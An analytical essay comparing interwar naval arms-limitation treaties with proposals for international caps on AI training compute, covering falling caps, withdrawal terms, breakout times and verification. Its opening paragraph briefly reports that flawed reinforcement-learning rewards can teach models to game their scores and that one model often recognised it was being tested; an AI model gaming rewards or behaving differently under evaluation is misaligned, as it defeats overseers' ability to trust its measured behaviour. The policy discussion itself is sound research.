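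AI may have something like a *Tomozuru* problem too. Kaplan argues that if companies limited only pretraining, they would apply very heavy reinforcement learning to small base models. Anthropic uses thousands of tasks in this stage, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. According to 机器之心, Anthropic ran automated checks for misaligned behaviour on four models that had gone through the same later training. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score, at 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best, at 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Four models from one company are limited evidence, but a cap that made AI models smaller and less reliable would not be worth having.

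### Falling caps and scheduled reviews

The proposed remedies differ in which of these gains they cover and in whether they work before a model exists.

| Remedy | Better algorithms and data | Reinforcement learning | Computing at use | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cap that falls each year | Yes, if the rate is right | Yes, if the count includes it | No | Before training |
| A limit on pretraining loss | Yes | No | No | Before reinforcement learning |
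| Tests of the finished model | Yes | Yes | Only as much as the test allows | After training |
| Restrictions on research | New methods only | New methods only | New methods only | Before anyone develops the method |

A falling cap is the simplest remedy, but negotiators would have to choose how fast it falls. If they cut it threefold each year and the true efficiency gain was sixfold, the effective compute allowed would double annually. If they cut it sixfold and the true gain was threefold, the effective compute allowed would halve each year, and universities and hospitals would needlessly lose permitted uses. At a sixfold cut, the cap would fall to the Scher draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in just over two and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring must cover more computing as efficiency improves. Chips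 also get about 1.3 times cheaper per operation each year, so more people would be able to afford prohibited runs.

The naval powers tried one falling limit of their own, a conditional cut from 16-inch to 14-inch battleship guns in the 1936 treaty. Japan didn't accept it, so the limit went back to 16 inches in 1937, and the United States redesigned its next battleships to carry the larger guns.

Article XXI of the Washington treaty also required the United States to arrange a review conference once the treaty had been in force for eight years, in 1931, to consider whether "possible technical and scientific developments" made changes necessary. The London conference of 1930 in effect took the place of this review, but it dealt mainly with the number and size of ships.

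Eight years between reviews was reasonable when a battleship took three or four years to build and served for twenty, but it would be far too long for a compute cap. After eight years of sixfold annual gains, a run at the cap would have about 1.7 million times as much effective compute as at the start. With threefold annual gains, it would have about 6,600 times as much. To keep effective compute from doubling between reviews, the parties would have to meet every four or five months at the faster rate, or every seven or eight at the slower one.

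The default when a review ends without agreement may matter even more than how often reviews are held. Under the Washington treaty, the old limits would have stayed in place. If a compute treaty did the same with a fixed FLOP cap, the limit would become looser every month as training became more efficient. A treaty could instead lower the cap by a set amount unless all the parties agreed to stop the reduction. I think that is the better default, although the country furthest behind in efficiency would have the most reason to object.

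### Limiting capability instead

Another remedy is to limit something closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for pretraining loss, which reflects the quality of the algorithms and data as well as the amount of compute. A limit on loss would not need to be tightened as efficiency improved.

A limit based on loss would need a common definition, as tonnage did. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so comparing loss per token directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

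Developers could also make a model's pretraining loss look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have an infinite measured loss. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Kaplan adds that customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by making it worse. To get a lower score on a broad test of capability, however, the company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test.

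Kaplan would therefore combine several measures: loss as an early warning, tests of the finished model's general abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does. Independent evaluators inside the company would have access to its unreleased models. These measures cover far more than a FLOP count does, but the most important tests come after training, which is why MIRI proposed FLOP limits instead. The tests also work better for companies that let evaluators in than for rival states, which would have to show each other their best models.

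### Restricting research

To stop efficiency gains at their source, Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. Governments would also rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

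Their first reason is the steady yearly gain, and their second is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress at their threefold rate. Their third reason is that someone might find a way to build AI with far less computing than current methods need. A falling cap could keep up with steady gains, but not with a sudden jump or an unannounced new approach.

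Larsen and colleagues raise a further problem with limiting models but not research. Companies would keep discovering better methods that they could not fully use, and anyone who stole those methods or broke the limit could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on pretraining loss, because even a temporary delay gives people more time, but they would prefer one that also slowed the research.

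The most basic objection is that governments should not forbid people to investigate a subject, and Scher and colleagues agree that doing so is normally a bad idea. They reply that the alternative would eventually be more intrusive. If training efficiency kept improving, ordinary computers could train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers instead of data centres. The arithmetic supports them. A single H100 would need almost 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but after three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains it could train an equally capable model in about 54 days.

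Critics also worry that a government with powers to track researchers and inspect their work could use those powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept the risk, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, international controls and transparency as safeguards, and point to existing secrecy rules for nuclear research. This reply will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon, but anyone else would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent a danger they think unlikely.

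A ban could also stop useful work. The same improvement might make a medical model cheaper to train and a general model more capable, and research on making AI safe often involves studying how to train it. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be as narrow as possible, but a narrower ban would give developers more room to describe banned research as permitted research.

I find their case weakest on enforcement. Nuclear research needs materials and equipment that inspectors can look for, while a better training method may be a few lines of code. Checks on approved methods would apply only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, and a researcher could test many ideas below that threshold on sixteen unmonitored H100s.

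## Japan's withdrawal and the speed of breakout

A country can legally escape a treaty's limits by withdrawing. Japan did this with the Washington treaty, giving the two years' notice it had agreed to in 1922. Its rivals still had time to respond when the treaty expired, because a battleship took about four years to build. A country that withdrew from a compute cap with its chips intact, however, could train a forbidden model within hours or weeks.

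### Sixty per cent or seventy

Before the First World War, Japanese naval planners calculated how large a fleet they would need to defeat an American one near Japan, assuming that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the US fleet would be 43 per cent stronger, which was not quite enough. At 60 per cent, the US fleet would be 67 per cent stronger. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) notes that Japan wanted 70 per cent for this reason but got 60.

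Japan's navy minister, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, accepted a 60 per cent ratio at Washington in return for the ban on new Pacific fortifications, which stopped the United States from building a main fleet base in Guam or the Philippines. Kato believed Japan could not afford a race against a much richer country, so he thought a ratio that also limited the Americans was a reasonable bargain. The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice Admiral Kanji Kato (no relation), considered the ratio dangerous and humiliating. Over the next decade, officers who accepted the limits became known as the treaty faction, and those who wanted to end them as the fleet faction.

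### The dispute of 1930

At the 1930 London conference, Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. The treaty allowed it about 60 per cent, but the Americans agreed to build their last three heavy cruisers so slowly that Japan would have roughly 70 per cent for most of the treaty's term. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted this over the objections of the Navy General Staff, which Kanji Kato now headed. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) quotes Kato's complaint that the treaty was "offering us the crumbs and telling us to eat them".

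The dispute soon turned to who had the right to limit the navy. The naval staff argued that the decision belonged to the emperor, on the navy's advice, and that the cabinet had exceeded its powers by instructing the delegates. Hamaguchi's government replied that the treaty also involved politics and economics. The Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, spent weeks examining the text and voted unanimously to ratify it.

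The government had won, but the treaty faction did not recover. According to Fanning, a junior officer met the returning navy minister with a dagger and called him a traitor. The minister resigned, as did Kanji Kato and two other senior admirals. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of the wounds the following August. Young naval officers killed another prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai, in May 1932. From 1933 a new navy minister, Mineo Osumi, forced many of the treaty faction's leading admirals to retire, which left few senior officers to defend the limits when Japan had to decide whether to keep them.

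### Notice and departure

Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. A country that wanted it to end on that date had to give notice by the end of 1934. If no country did, the treaty would continue until two years after one gave notice. Notice from any one of the five member countries would end the treaty for all of them.

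In October 1934, at preliminary talks in London, Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for every navy. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, the American naval attaché in Tokyo had predicted on 7 September that Japan would make this demand and would denounce the treaty before the end of the year.

Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December, two days before the deadline, Japan gave notice through its ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels", and he denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, expressed regret in *Press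 Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) but acknowledged that any nation could decline to renew a treaty.

The Washington treaty required all five countries to meet within a year of a notice to end it, and they met in London on 9 December 1935. Japan again proposed a common upper limit. Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, gave the final American reply on 15 January 1936. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he argued that "equal armaments do not insure equal security", because a country's safety also depends on distance, coastline, land and air forces, and how far away its possessions are. A country with strong natural defences and an equal navy would have far more strength than it needed to defend itself. Davis also pointed out that parity was itself a ratio. Japan then told the conference's chairman that it could "no longer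 usefully participate", according to Papers Past's *Naval Limitation*.

Better diplomacy might not have settled the dispute over the fleet ratio. Japanese planners assumed that Japan was safe only if its fleet had at least two-thirds of the American fleet's strength. But a fleet that strong could also stop the US Navy from relieving the Philippines, an American possession much closer to Japan than to Hawaii. No ratio could have satisfied both countries while each had something to defend in the same waters.

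Leaving the treaty probably made Japan's position worse. The United States was still below its own treaty limits when Congress authorised 102 more ships in 1934. Papers Past's *The Withdrawal* quotes the British naval writer Hector Bywater, who thought Japan's departure had made it inevitable that the Americans would complete this programme and have the world's largest navy by 1942. In 1940 Congress authorised a further expansion of about 70 per cent. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet had reached about 70 per cent of American strength and would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Tomosaburo Kato had accepted the ratio in 1922 to avoid such a race.

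### What Japan had prepared

In October 1934, two months before Saito's assurance, the Navy General Staff had asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns, which became *Yamato*. The planners expected the United States to avoid building ships too wide for the Panama Canal, so they hoped Japan could offset American numbers with stronger ships. The treaty allowed this design work because it limited only what a country built or acquired. Japan laid *Yamato*'s keel ten months after the treaty expired.

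The navy had also built or kept ships that it could later convert.

| Ships | While the limits applied | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Yamato* | Design studies from October 1934 | Keel laid in November 1937; in service in December 1941 |
| *Mogami* class (four cruisers) | Built with 6.1-inch guns | Refitted with 8-inch guns by 1940 |
| *Tone* class (two cruisers) | Laid down in 1934 and 1935 for 6.1-inch guns | Completed in 1938 and 1939 with 8-inch guns |
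| *Hiei* (battleship) | Partly disarmed and used for training | Returned to service as a battleship in 1940 |
| Two submarine tenders | Laid down in 1934 and 1935 | Converted to aircraft carriers by early 1942 |

Designers had planned the *Mogami* class so that the navy could swap each triple 6.1-inch turret for a twin 8-inch one. After the change, each ship had ten guns instead of fifteen, but the larger shells weighed more than twice as much, so a full salvo was about 50 per cent heavier. The smaller guns fired faster, which offset part of the gain. The navy reused some of the old turrets as *Yamato*'s secondary armament.

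The London treaty had allowed Japan twelve heavy cruisers and the United States eighteen. Japan raised its total to eighteen by changing the guns of the *Mogami* and *Tone* classes, which had counted towards a different allowance. It thus reached the parity it had demanded in London, though only in heavy cruisers.

Britain also prepared for the end of the ban on new battleships, and laid the keel of *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the day after the ban ended. Unlike Japan, Britain intended to stay within the limits of the 1936 treaty, and it told the other signatories what it was building.

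### The escalator clauses

The countries that signed the 1936 treaty knew that Japan might build larger ships than the treaty allowed, so the escalator clause let them respond in kind. Under Article 25 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a signatory first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. They would then consult to try to keep the excess small. Three months after the notice, every signatory could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. Article 26 covered other changes in circumstances, but it let a country change only its announced building programme, not the size of its ships.

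The gun limit returned to 16 inches automatically in April 1937, with no need for consultation. Britain kept 14-inch guns in its *King George V* class because changing them would have delayed the ships. The Americans had designed their *North Carolina* class so that turrets with three 16-inch guns could replace turrets with four 14-inch guns, and they made the change before laying the first keel. The *Mogami* class had used the same idea, but in the American case the 1936 treaty expressly provided for the larger gun. The *North Carolina* class's armour was still designed to resist 14-inch shells.

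The signatories used Article 25, the escalator clause, in 1938. According to Papers Past's *Japan's Naval Policy*, Britain and the United States decided at the start of February to ask whether Japan intended to build battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say. Evening Star's *Japan's Naval Policy* (1938) reported that Hull wanted to know whether London and Paris agreed that the refusal justified using the clause. They did, and all three governments gave notice at the end of March. State Department cables in an FBI file published by The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents, show that the British wanted a new limit of about 42,000 tons, enough for a ship with nine 16-inch guns. The three countries settled on 45,000 tons (Office of the Historian, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*).

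The clause let the signatories respond without proof while keeping them within a common limit, but they had to guess how far to raise that limit. *Yamato* was about 19,000 tons over the new figure. Japan had laid the ship's keel three months before the signatories asked their question, but this delay did little harm because the ship was still almost four years from completion.

An escalator clause would suit a compute cap less well than it suited naval limits. In the three months that Article 25 set aside for consultation, a country with 100,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Responding in kind might also be dangerous. A larger American battleship offset a larger Japanese one, but anyone who fears losing control of superintelligence would think a second project to build it adds to the danger.

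The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let members take "protective actions" against any country developing superintelligence, up to sabotage or military strikes on data centres, but would not let them match a violator.

### Four years or 29 days

Breakout time is how long a party needs to gain a forbidden capability after deciding to leave or break a limit. For a battleship, most of this time was construction. *Yamato* took four years and one month from keel-laying to commissioning, and *North Carolina* took about three and a half years. The Washington treaty's replacement rules implied about three years, since a country could lay down a replacement when the old ship was 17 years old and finish it when the old ship was 20.

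The chip formula used earlier gives the time a training run takes. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. This assumption is more cautious than Scher and colleagues' 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, so the times below are about two and a half times as long as theirs would be.

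| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.6 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 700,000 | 1 hour | 4 days |

With 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a fiftieth of the time needed to build *Yamato*. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, so 10^26 FLOP is only a convenient size for comparison. This estimate also leaves out collecting data, testing methods and the later stages of training, which could add months. But a government could do much of the preparation before it left an agreement, as Japan did when it designed *Yamato* while the treaty was still in force.

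A long notice period would not solve this problem. Suppose a country gave two years' notice of leaving a compute cap, and inspectors watched its chips until the last day. The other countries would have two years' warning, but the country might finish its first large model only 29 days after the inspectors left. By contrast, Japan's rivals had almost five years after its notice expired before *Yamato* entered service. Notice would give the other countries lasting protection only if the departing country also lost the use of its chips, which would require a reliable chip registry.

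The time available could also shrink while everyone complied. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But the model assumes that each country's computing capacity doubles every six months, even during the pause, so the follower would catch up faster if it secretly resumed work later. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

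Inspectors who needed ten months to detect a breach would therefore be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Faster detection costs more, but with the costs and benefits Gan assumes, both countries would still gain from the agreement for the first 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts for the United States and China. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable. In its main example, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader but still lose the race to the final level of capability.

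The naval treaties made breakout slower by shrinking the industry that built warships. With few battleships to build, British firms closed or ran down the plants that made heavy guns and armour, and in 1938 the Admiralty had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia. To get a similar effect, the draft from Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. The limit would allow countries to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to stockpile chips for use after leaving. The draft also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment more strictly than exports of chips, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw.

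### How a country would leave a compute cap

The two most detailed sets of exit terms differ on whom a notice period should protect. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", a phrase from nuclear treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The other countries could still take protective actions against it afterwards.

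Under an equivalent naval rule, Japan would have had to surrender or scrap its battleships and shipyards before it could leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. If the departing country obeyed them, such terms would keep it from training a forbidden model soon after the notice period ended. But a government that wanted its chips for a training run would have little reason to give notice if that meant losing them, and it might expel the inspectors instead. The other countries would then have to decide within days whether to use force, possibly against a nuclear power.

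Scher and colleagues mention ways to make the terms harder to defy. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or build chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. These measures would work without the departing government's cooperation, but each would give a rival power over computers that hospitals and banks might also depend on. A government that expected a crisis might fear that the other side would use its switch first.

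Finke (2026) recommends a much easier exit in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A single country could also leave with four months' notice in response to extraordinary events.

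Finke bases the four-month notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and began building a site for them, members would need to be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre using a gigawatt of power was 12 months, but one developer had completed a large site in about four. Finke therefore chose four months, which is shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. The figure would change if construction became faster or if members could reliably track outsiders' chips. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

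This reasoning applies to an outsider that still has to build its data centre, but a departing member would already have one. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, a gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Finke also assumes a limit near the size of the largest current training runs. Under the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose, an outsider would not need a gigawatt site, because a thousand chips in one large room could exceed the cap in a month.

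| | Washington treaty | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least until the end of 1936 | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice | Two years | 12 months | Four months |
| Reason required | None | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Effect of one country leaving | Treaty ends for everyone | Others remain bound | Others remain bound |
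| Equipment | Leaver keeps it | Leaver gives up or disables it | Leaver keeps it |

A short notice period helps a member that is worried about an outsider, while a long one helps the members that remain when another leaves. The better choice depends on which danger is more likely. If the United States and China were both members, no outsider would be close to matching them at first, so the larger danger would be one of them leaving. That favours the longer notice period and the chip controls in the Scher draft, although those terms would also be hardest to enforce in that case.

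Finke's easier terms may make a government more willing to join, and less likely to cheat if it changes its mind, because it knows it can leave lawfully. Japan kept the treaty in force until the first date on which it could end, and gave its rivals two years to plan. But Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing, and the members might then need further limits to stop them.

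### Whether national shares would cause the same resentment

Tonnage shares caused resentment partly because everyone could read them as a ranking. Papers Past's *No Ratios* reports that in November 1934 Saito told an American audience that Japan regarded the ratio system as "inappropriate" and wanted parity. Japan had no way to earn a larger share of battleships under the treaty. It could ask the others to reconsider, but they had to agree unanimously, so all it could do alone was end the treaty.

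The Scher draft assigns no national shares, but a country with more chips could still carry out more approved runs and serve more users with existing models. If the Executive Council limited chip production, it would also have to decide who received the new chips. Dividing them in proportion to current holdings would preserve the American lead and put China in a position like Japan's. Countries outside the two-member council would have even less say. Scher and colleagues also allow lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and admit that other members might see this as unfair.

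Equal shares would remove that grievance but might make the agreement harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind in capability would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This resembles Davis's objection to naval parity, except that in Gan's model better inspection can make up for the shorter catch-up time.

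A treaty could start from current chip holdings and move towards equal shares in steps on fixed dates. The country with fewer chips would then have a reason to stay, because its share would grow without anyone's permission. The country with more would probably insist that each step depend on faster detection, since it would have less time to respond to a violation as its lead shrank.

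## Whether better verification would have saved the treaties

The naval treaties had no inspectors, but inspectors would not have changed two events in their collapse. Britain did nothing when it learned that an Italian cruiser was heavier than the treaty allowed, and Japan ended the Washington treaty by giving lawful notice.

### A comparison of interwar agreements

In 1968 Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi compared the arms control agreements of 1918 to 1939 in a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It covered the armistices and peace treaties that the victors imposed after the First World War, the naval treaties, and several agreements that kept forts or troops out of disputed places such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Burns and Urquidi looked at why governments proposed each agreement, how they negotiated it, what supervision it had, and whether the parties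 kept it.

Burns and Urquidi found no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance. The Versailles treaty had the most elaborate inspections and many violations, while agreements that relied on national honour seemed to have few, but Burns and Urquidi explained this difference by how each agreement came about. The victors had imposed the Versailles limits on Germany, which wanted to escape them, whereas the naval powers had negotiated theirs and each expected to benefit.

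Burns and Urquidi judged that the signatories had honoured the naval treaties. At the Nuremberg trials, prosecutors alleged that Germany had built larger capital ships and more submarines than its agreement with Britain allowed, but Burns and Urquidi wrote that the evidence did not support the charges.

Germany, Japan and Italy broke naval limits they had freely negotiated, and declared false tonnages for their ships. *Bismarck* was at least 6,000 tons over the limit. In 1991 Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, estimated that Japan had understated its cruisers by up to 3,000 tons each.

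This weakens Burns and Urquidi's explanation, but part of it still holds. Governments seem to have kept negotiated limits better than imposed ones. Germany evaded the Versailles limits on soldiers and weapons, in some cases systematically, while the governments that cheated on the naval treaties mostly built the permitted number of ships and made some of them too heavy. Burns and Urquidi's main finding also holds, at least literally, because governments broke agreements both with and without inspectors.

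But the comparison could never have shown whether inspection works. Inspectors find violations, so uninspected agreements look cleaner than they are. The Allies also sent inspectors to Germany because they expected it to cheat. Suppose ten agreements bind hostile governments and ten bind friendly ones, and that without inspectors, the hostile governments would break eight and the friendly ones would break one. If inspectors go only to the hostile group and deter three of the eight violations, governments still break five inspected agreements and only one uninspected one. Inspection would then appear to make cheating five times as likely.

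### The inspectors in Germany

Unlike the naval powers, the Allies after 1919 had control commissions that could visit sites and check that Germany was disarming. There was one each for the German army, navy and air force. Burns and Urquidi judge that the commissions' reports and the estimates of military attachés measured German violations with remarkable accuracy.

A commission that found a violation first complained to the German government. If that failed, it passed the complaint to the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of Allied diplomats, which negotiated with Berlin. The conference's last resort was to recommend that the Allies occupy Germany's frontier provinces until Germany complied. Some governments, particularly the British, thought this was too severe for many of the violations, so the Allies increasingly tolerated them. The military inspectors left in January 1927.

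Later governments have also struggled to act on violations they knew about. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) compares the German case with disputes over a Soviet radar, Iraq's weapons and North Korea's nuclear programme. By its dates, the shortest of the four cases lasted ten years.

### Why breaches brought no protest

The naval treaties set no penalty for a breach. Under the usual rule, a breach by one party released the others from their obligations, so a government that proved a breach could tolerate it, argue about it or abandon the limits. The Washington treaty let a government call a conference if changed circumstances affected its security, but the conference could amend the treaty only if all the parties agreed, including the one accused of the breach.

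Britain had little to gain by complaining about *Gorizia* in 1936. The treaty was about to expire, and the extra weight of one class of cruisers did not threaten the Royal Navy. Britain was also trying to repair its relations with Italy after the dispute over Ethiopia, and a public accusation could have pushed Mussolini closer to Germany. These reasons are inferences from the situation, but they would explain Britain's silence.

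Britain had suspicions about Japan and Germany but no proof. A ship designer's opinion would not have persuaded a government that denied the charge, and producing an intercepted message would have warned the other side to change its codes. The Admiralty also valued the 1935 agreement with Germany, partly as a source of information about German construction, and an accusation might have ended it. The false draught misled some officers into an innocent explanation for *Bismarck*'s broad and apparently shallow hull, which they thought suited the Baltic.

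Governments did complain about things their rivals did openly. Hoffman notes that Britain protested at how the US Navy modernised its old battleships. But the complaint did not put the treaty at risk, because the dispute was over what the rules allowed.

Regular inspections might still have deterred some cheating, since Italy's admirals approved an overweight design knowing that nobody would weigh it. Inspections could also have calmed false suspicions. Burns and Urquidi describe how French intelligence consistently overestimated German violations, which made France less willing to revise the Versailles terms and increased hostility on both sides. American officers at first scorned the idea of inspections, but rumours that Japan was fortifying its islands gradually changed their minds. Belief in these rumours also helped convince Americans that Japan would not keep any treaty.

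### Rival explanations of the collapse

Burns and Urquidi blame the treaties' failure on Japanese expansion. In their account, the naval powers had accepted limits to save money, and the system failed when Japan's leaders came to value an empire more than the savings. These leaders thought, probably correctly, that the limits might hinder expansion. The 1922 bargain had also depended on British and Japanese admirals holding similar ideas about sea power and the next naval war.

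Other writers put more weight on how little the United States built. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, argues that the treaties made it harder to rearm. Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might limit or scrap, and some leaders feared that building even to the permitted level would start a race. Japan then saw a chance to strike before its rivals caught up. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Kaufman (1990), in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, also criticizes the effect of naval limitation on American preparedness.

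Hoffman replies that Congress was cutting the navy before any treaty. It rejected Wilson's 1919 programme and the next year voted overwhelmingly for a disarmament conference. Between 1923 and 1932 it authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed. Hoffman concludes that without the treaties, the American fleet would have been no larger and nothing would have limited the Japanese fleet.

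Hoffman is more convincing about the 1920s, when Congress left much of the permitted tonnage unbuilt. Costlow's own first lesson, that arms control mostly ratifies what governments have already decided, also makes it harder to blame the treaties for American weakness. Costlow's case is stronger for the mid-1930s, when American leaders were still trying to preserve the limits as Japan prepared to abandon them.

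A third explanation is that the later conferences bargained mainly over ships. The 1922 limits had come with two political treaties, one providing for consultation in a Pacific crisis and the other promising respect for China's territory. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, attributes much of the early success to this link between naval limits and political agreements. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, a new tonnage ratio could not settle the dispute that made both sides want larger fleets.

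Before it ended, the system also controlled competition in battleships and helped leadership pass peacefully from Britain to the United States, according to Hall (1987). Hoffman notes that Japan completed no new battleships during the fifteen-year break in construction. He estimates that without an agreement Japan would have had 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength instead of 60, so the Americans gave up little for these benefits.

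Better inspection would have made little difference under any of these explanations. Britain and the United States knew during the 1920s that Japan was building many smaller warships, and chose not to match it. They also had two years' warning that Japan was leaving the treaty. Inspectors could have told them the true weight of the *Mogami* class, but that would not have shown them how to reconcile Japan's plans for China with their own interests.

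### Who would respond to a breach of a compute cap

Countries that cheated on the naval treaties gained little from it. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra size of Japan's cruisers affected the outcome of any battle, and most of the Japanese navy's early victories near Guadalcanal came from better tactics, training and weapons. A secret training run could matter far more if it produced the kind of AI that a cap is meant to prevent. Detecting violations is therefore more important for a compute cap than it was for the naval treaties, but only if governments have agreed how to respond.

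Scher and colleagues propose short deadlines. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions.

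Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder agreement between the United States and China. It would allow large training runs as long as each country declared them in advance and let the other monitor them. Daley wants the parties to decide beforehand which breaches are significant and what escalating consequences will follow.

| | Washington treaty | Versailles treaty | Scher and colleagues | Daley |
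|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a breach | Each government | Allied commissions and the Conference of Ambassadors | The Executive Council | Not specified; a joint technical body examines the evidence |
| Early response | None specified | Complaint to Germany | Request for an explanation, then an inspection | Rapid challenge and closer inspection |
| Strongest response | The others abandon the limits | Occupation of German territory | Sabotage or military strikes | Loss of access to the other's market is one example |

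The Scher draft is weakest when the United States or China is the accused. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would remove the veto, though it would work only with a larger council.

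If the council were deadlocked, a country with "credible evidence" could still take protective actions alone, and the council would review them afterwards. Under the draft, sanctions and other peaceful measures should come first except in an emergency. But sanctions between the two largest economies would hurt both, and an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. An American president who suspected China would have much the same options as the Allies had in the 1920s, either too weak to stop the violation or too severe to use.

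Even without a veto, the procedure could take too long. Daley writes that discovering a prohibited run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The procedure allows five days for an explanation and one for access, so it could take six days even if the council decided immediately. In that time, at 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap, and 100,000 could perform twenty times the cap.

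An automatic first step would help, such as suspending training at a site, without a vote, until inspectors have explained a serious discrepancy. If the alarm proved false, the accused would lose only a few days of work, so governments might accept this rule in advance. They would want much stronger evidence before taking chips away or attacking a data centre.

### False alarms and adequate evidence

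Even a fairly accurate monitoring system would produce many false alarms, because most sites would be compliant. Suppose a country has 1,000 monitored sites, five of which secretly run prohibited training. A check that catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant sites would produce about 24 alarms, of which only four or five would be genuine. Those 24 alarms would exceed the 20 challenge inspections a year that the Scher draft allows in any one country.

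If a second, independent check had the same error rates, about four violating sites would fail both checks, and on average fewer than one compliant site would. About 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would be genuine. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of evidence, but the calculation holds only if the checks' errors are unrelated. Two checks that both relied on the developer's own figures could both be wrong for the same reason.

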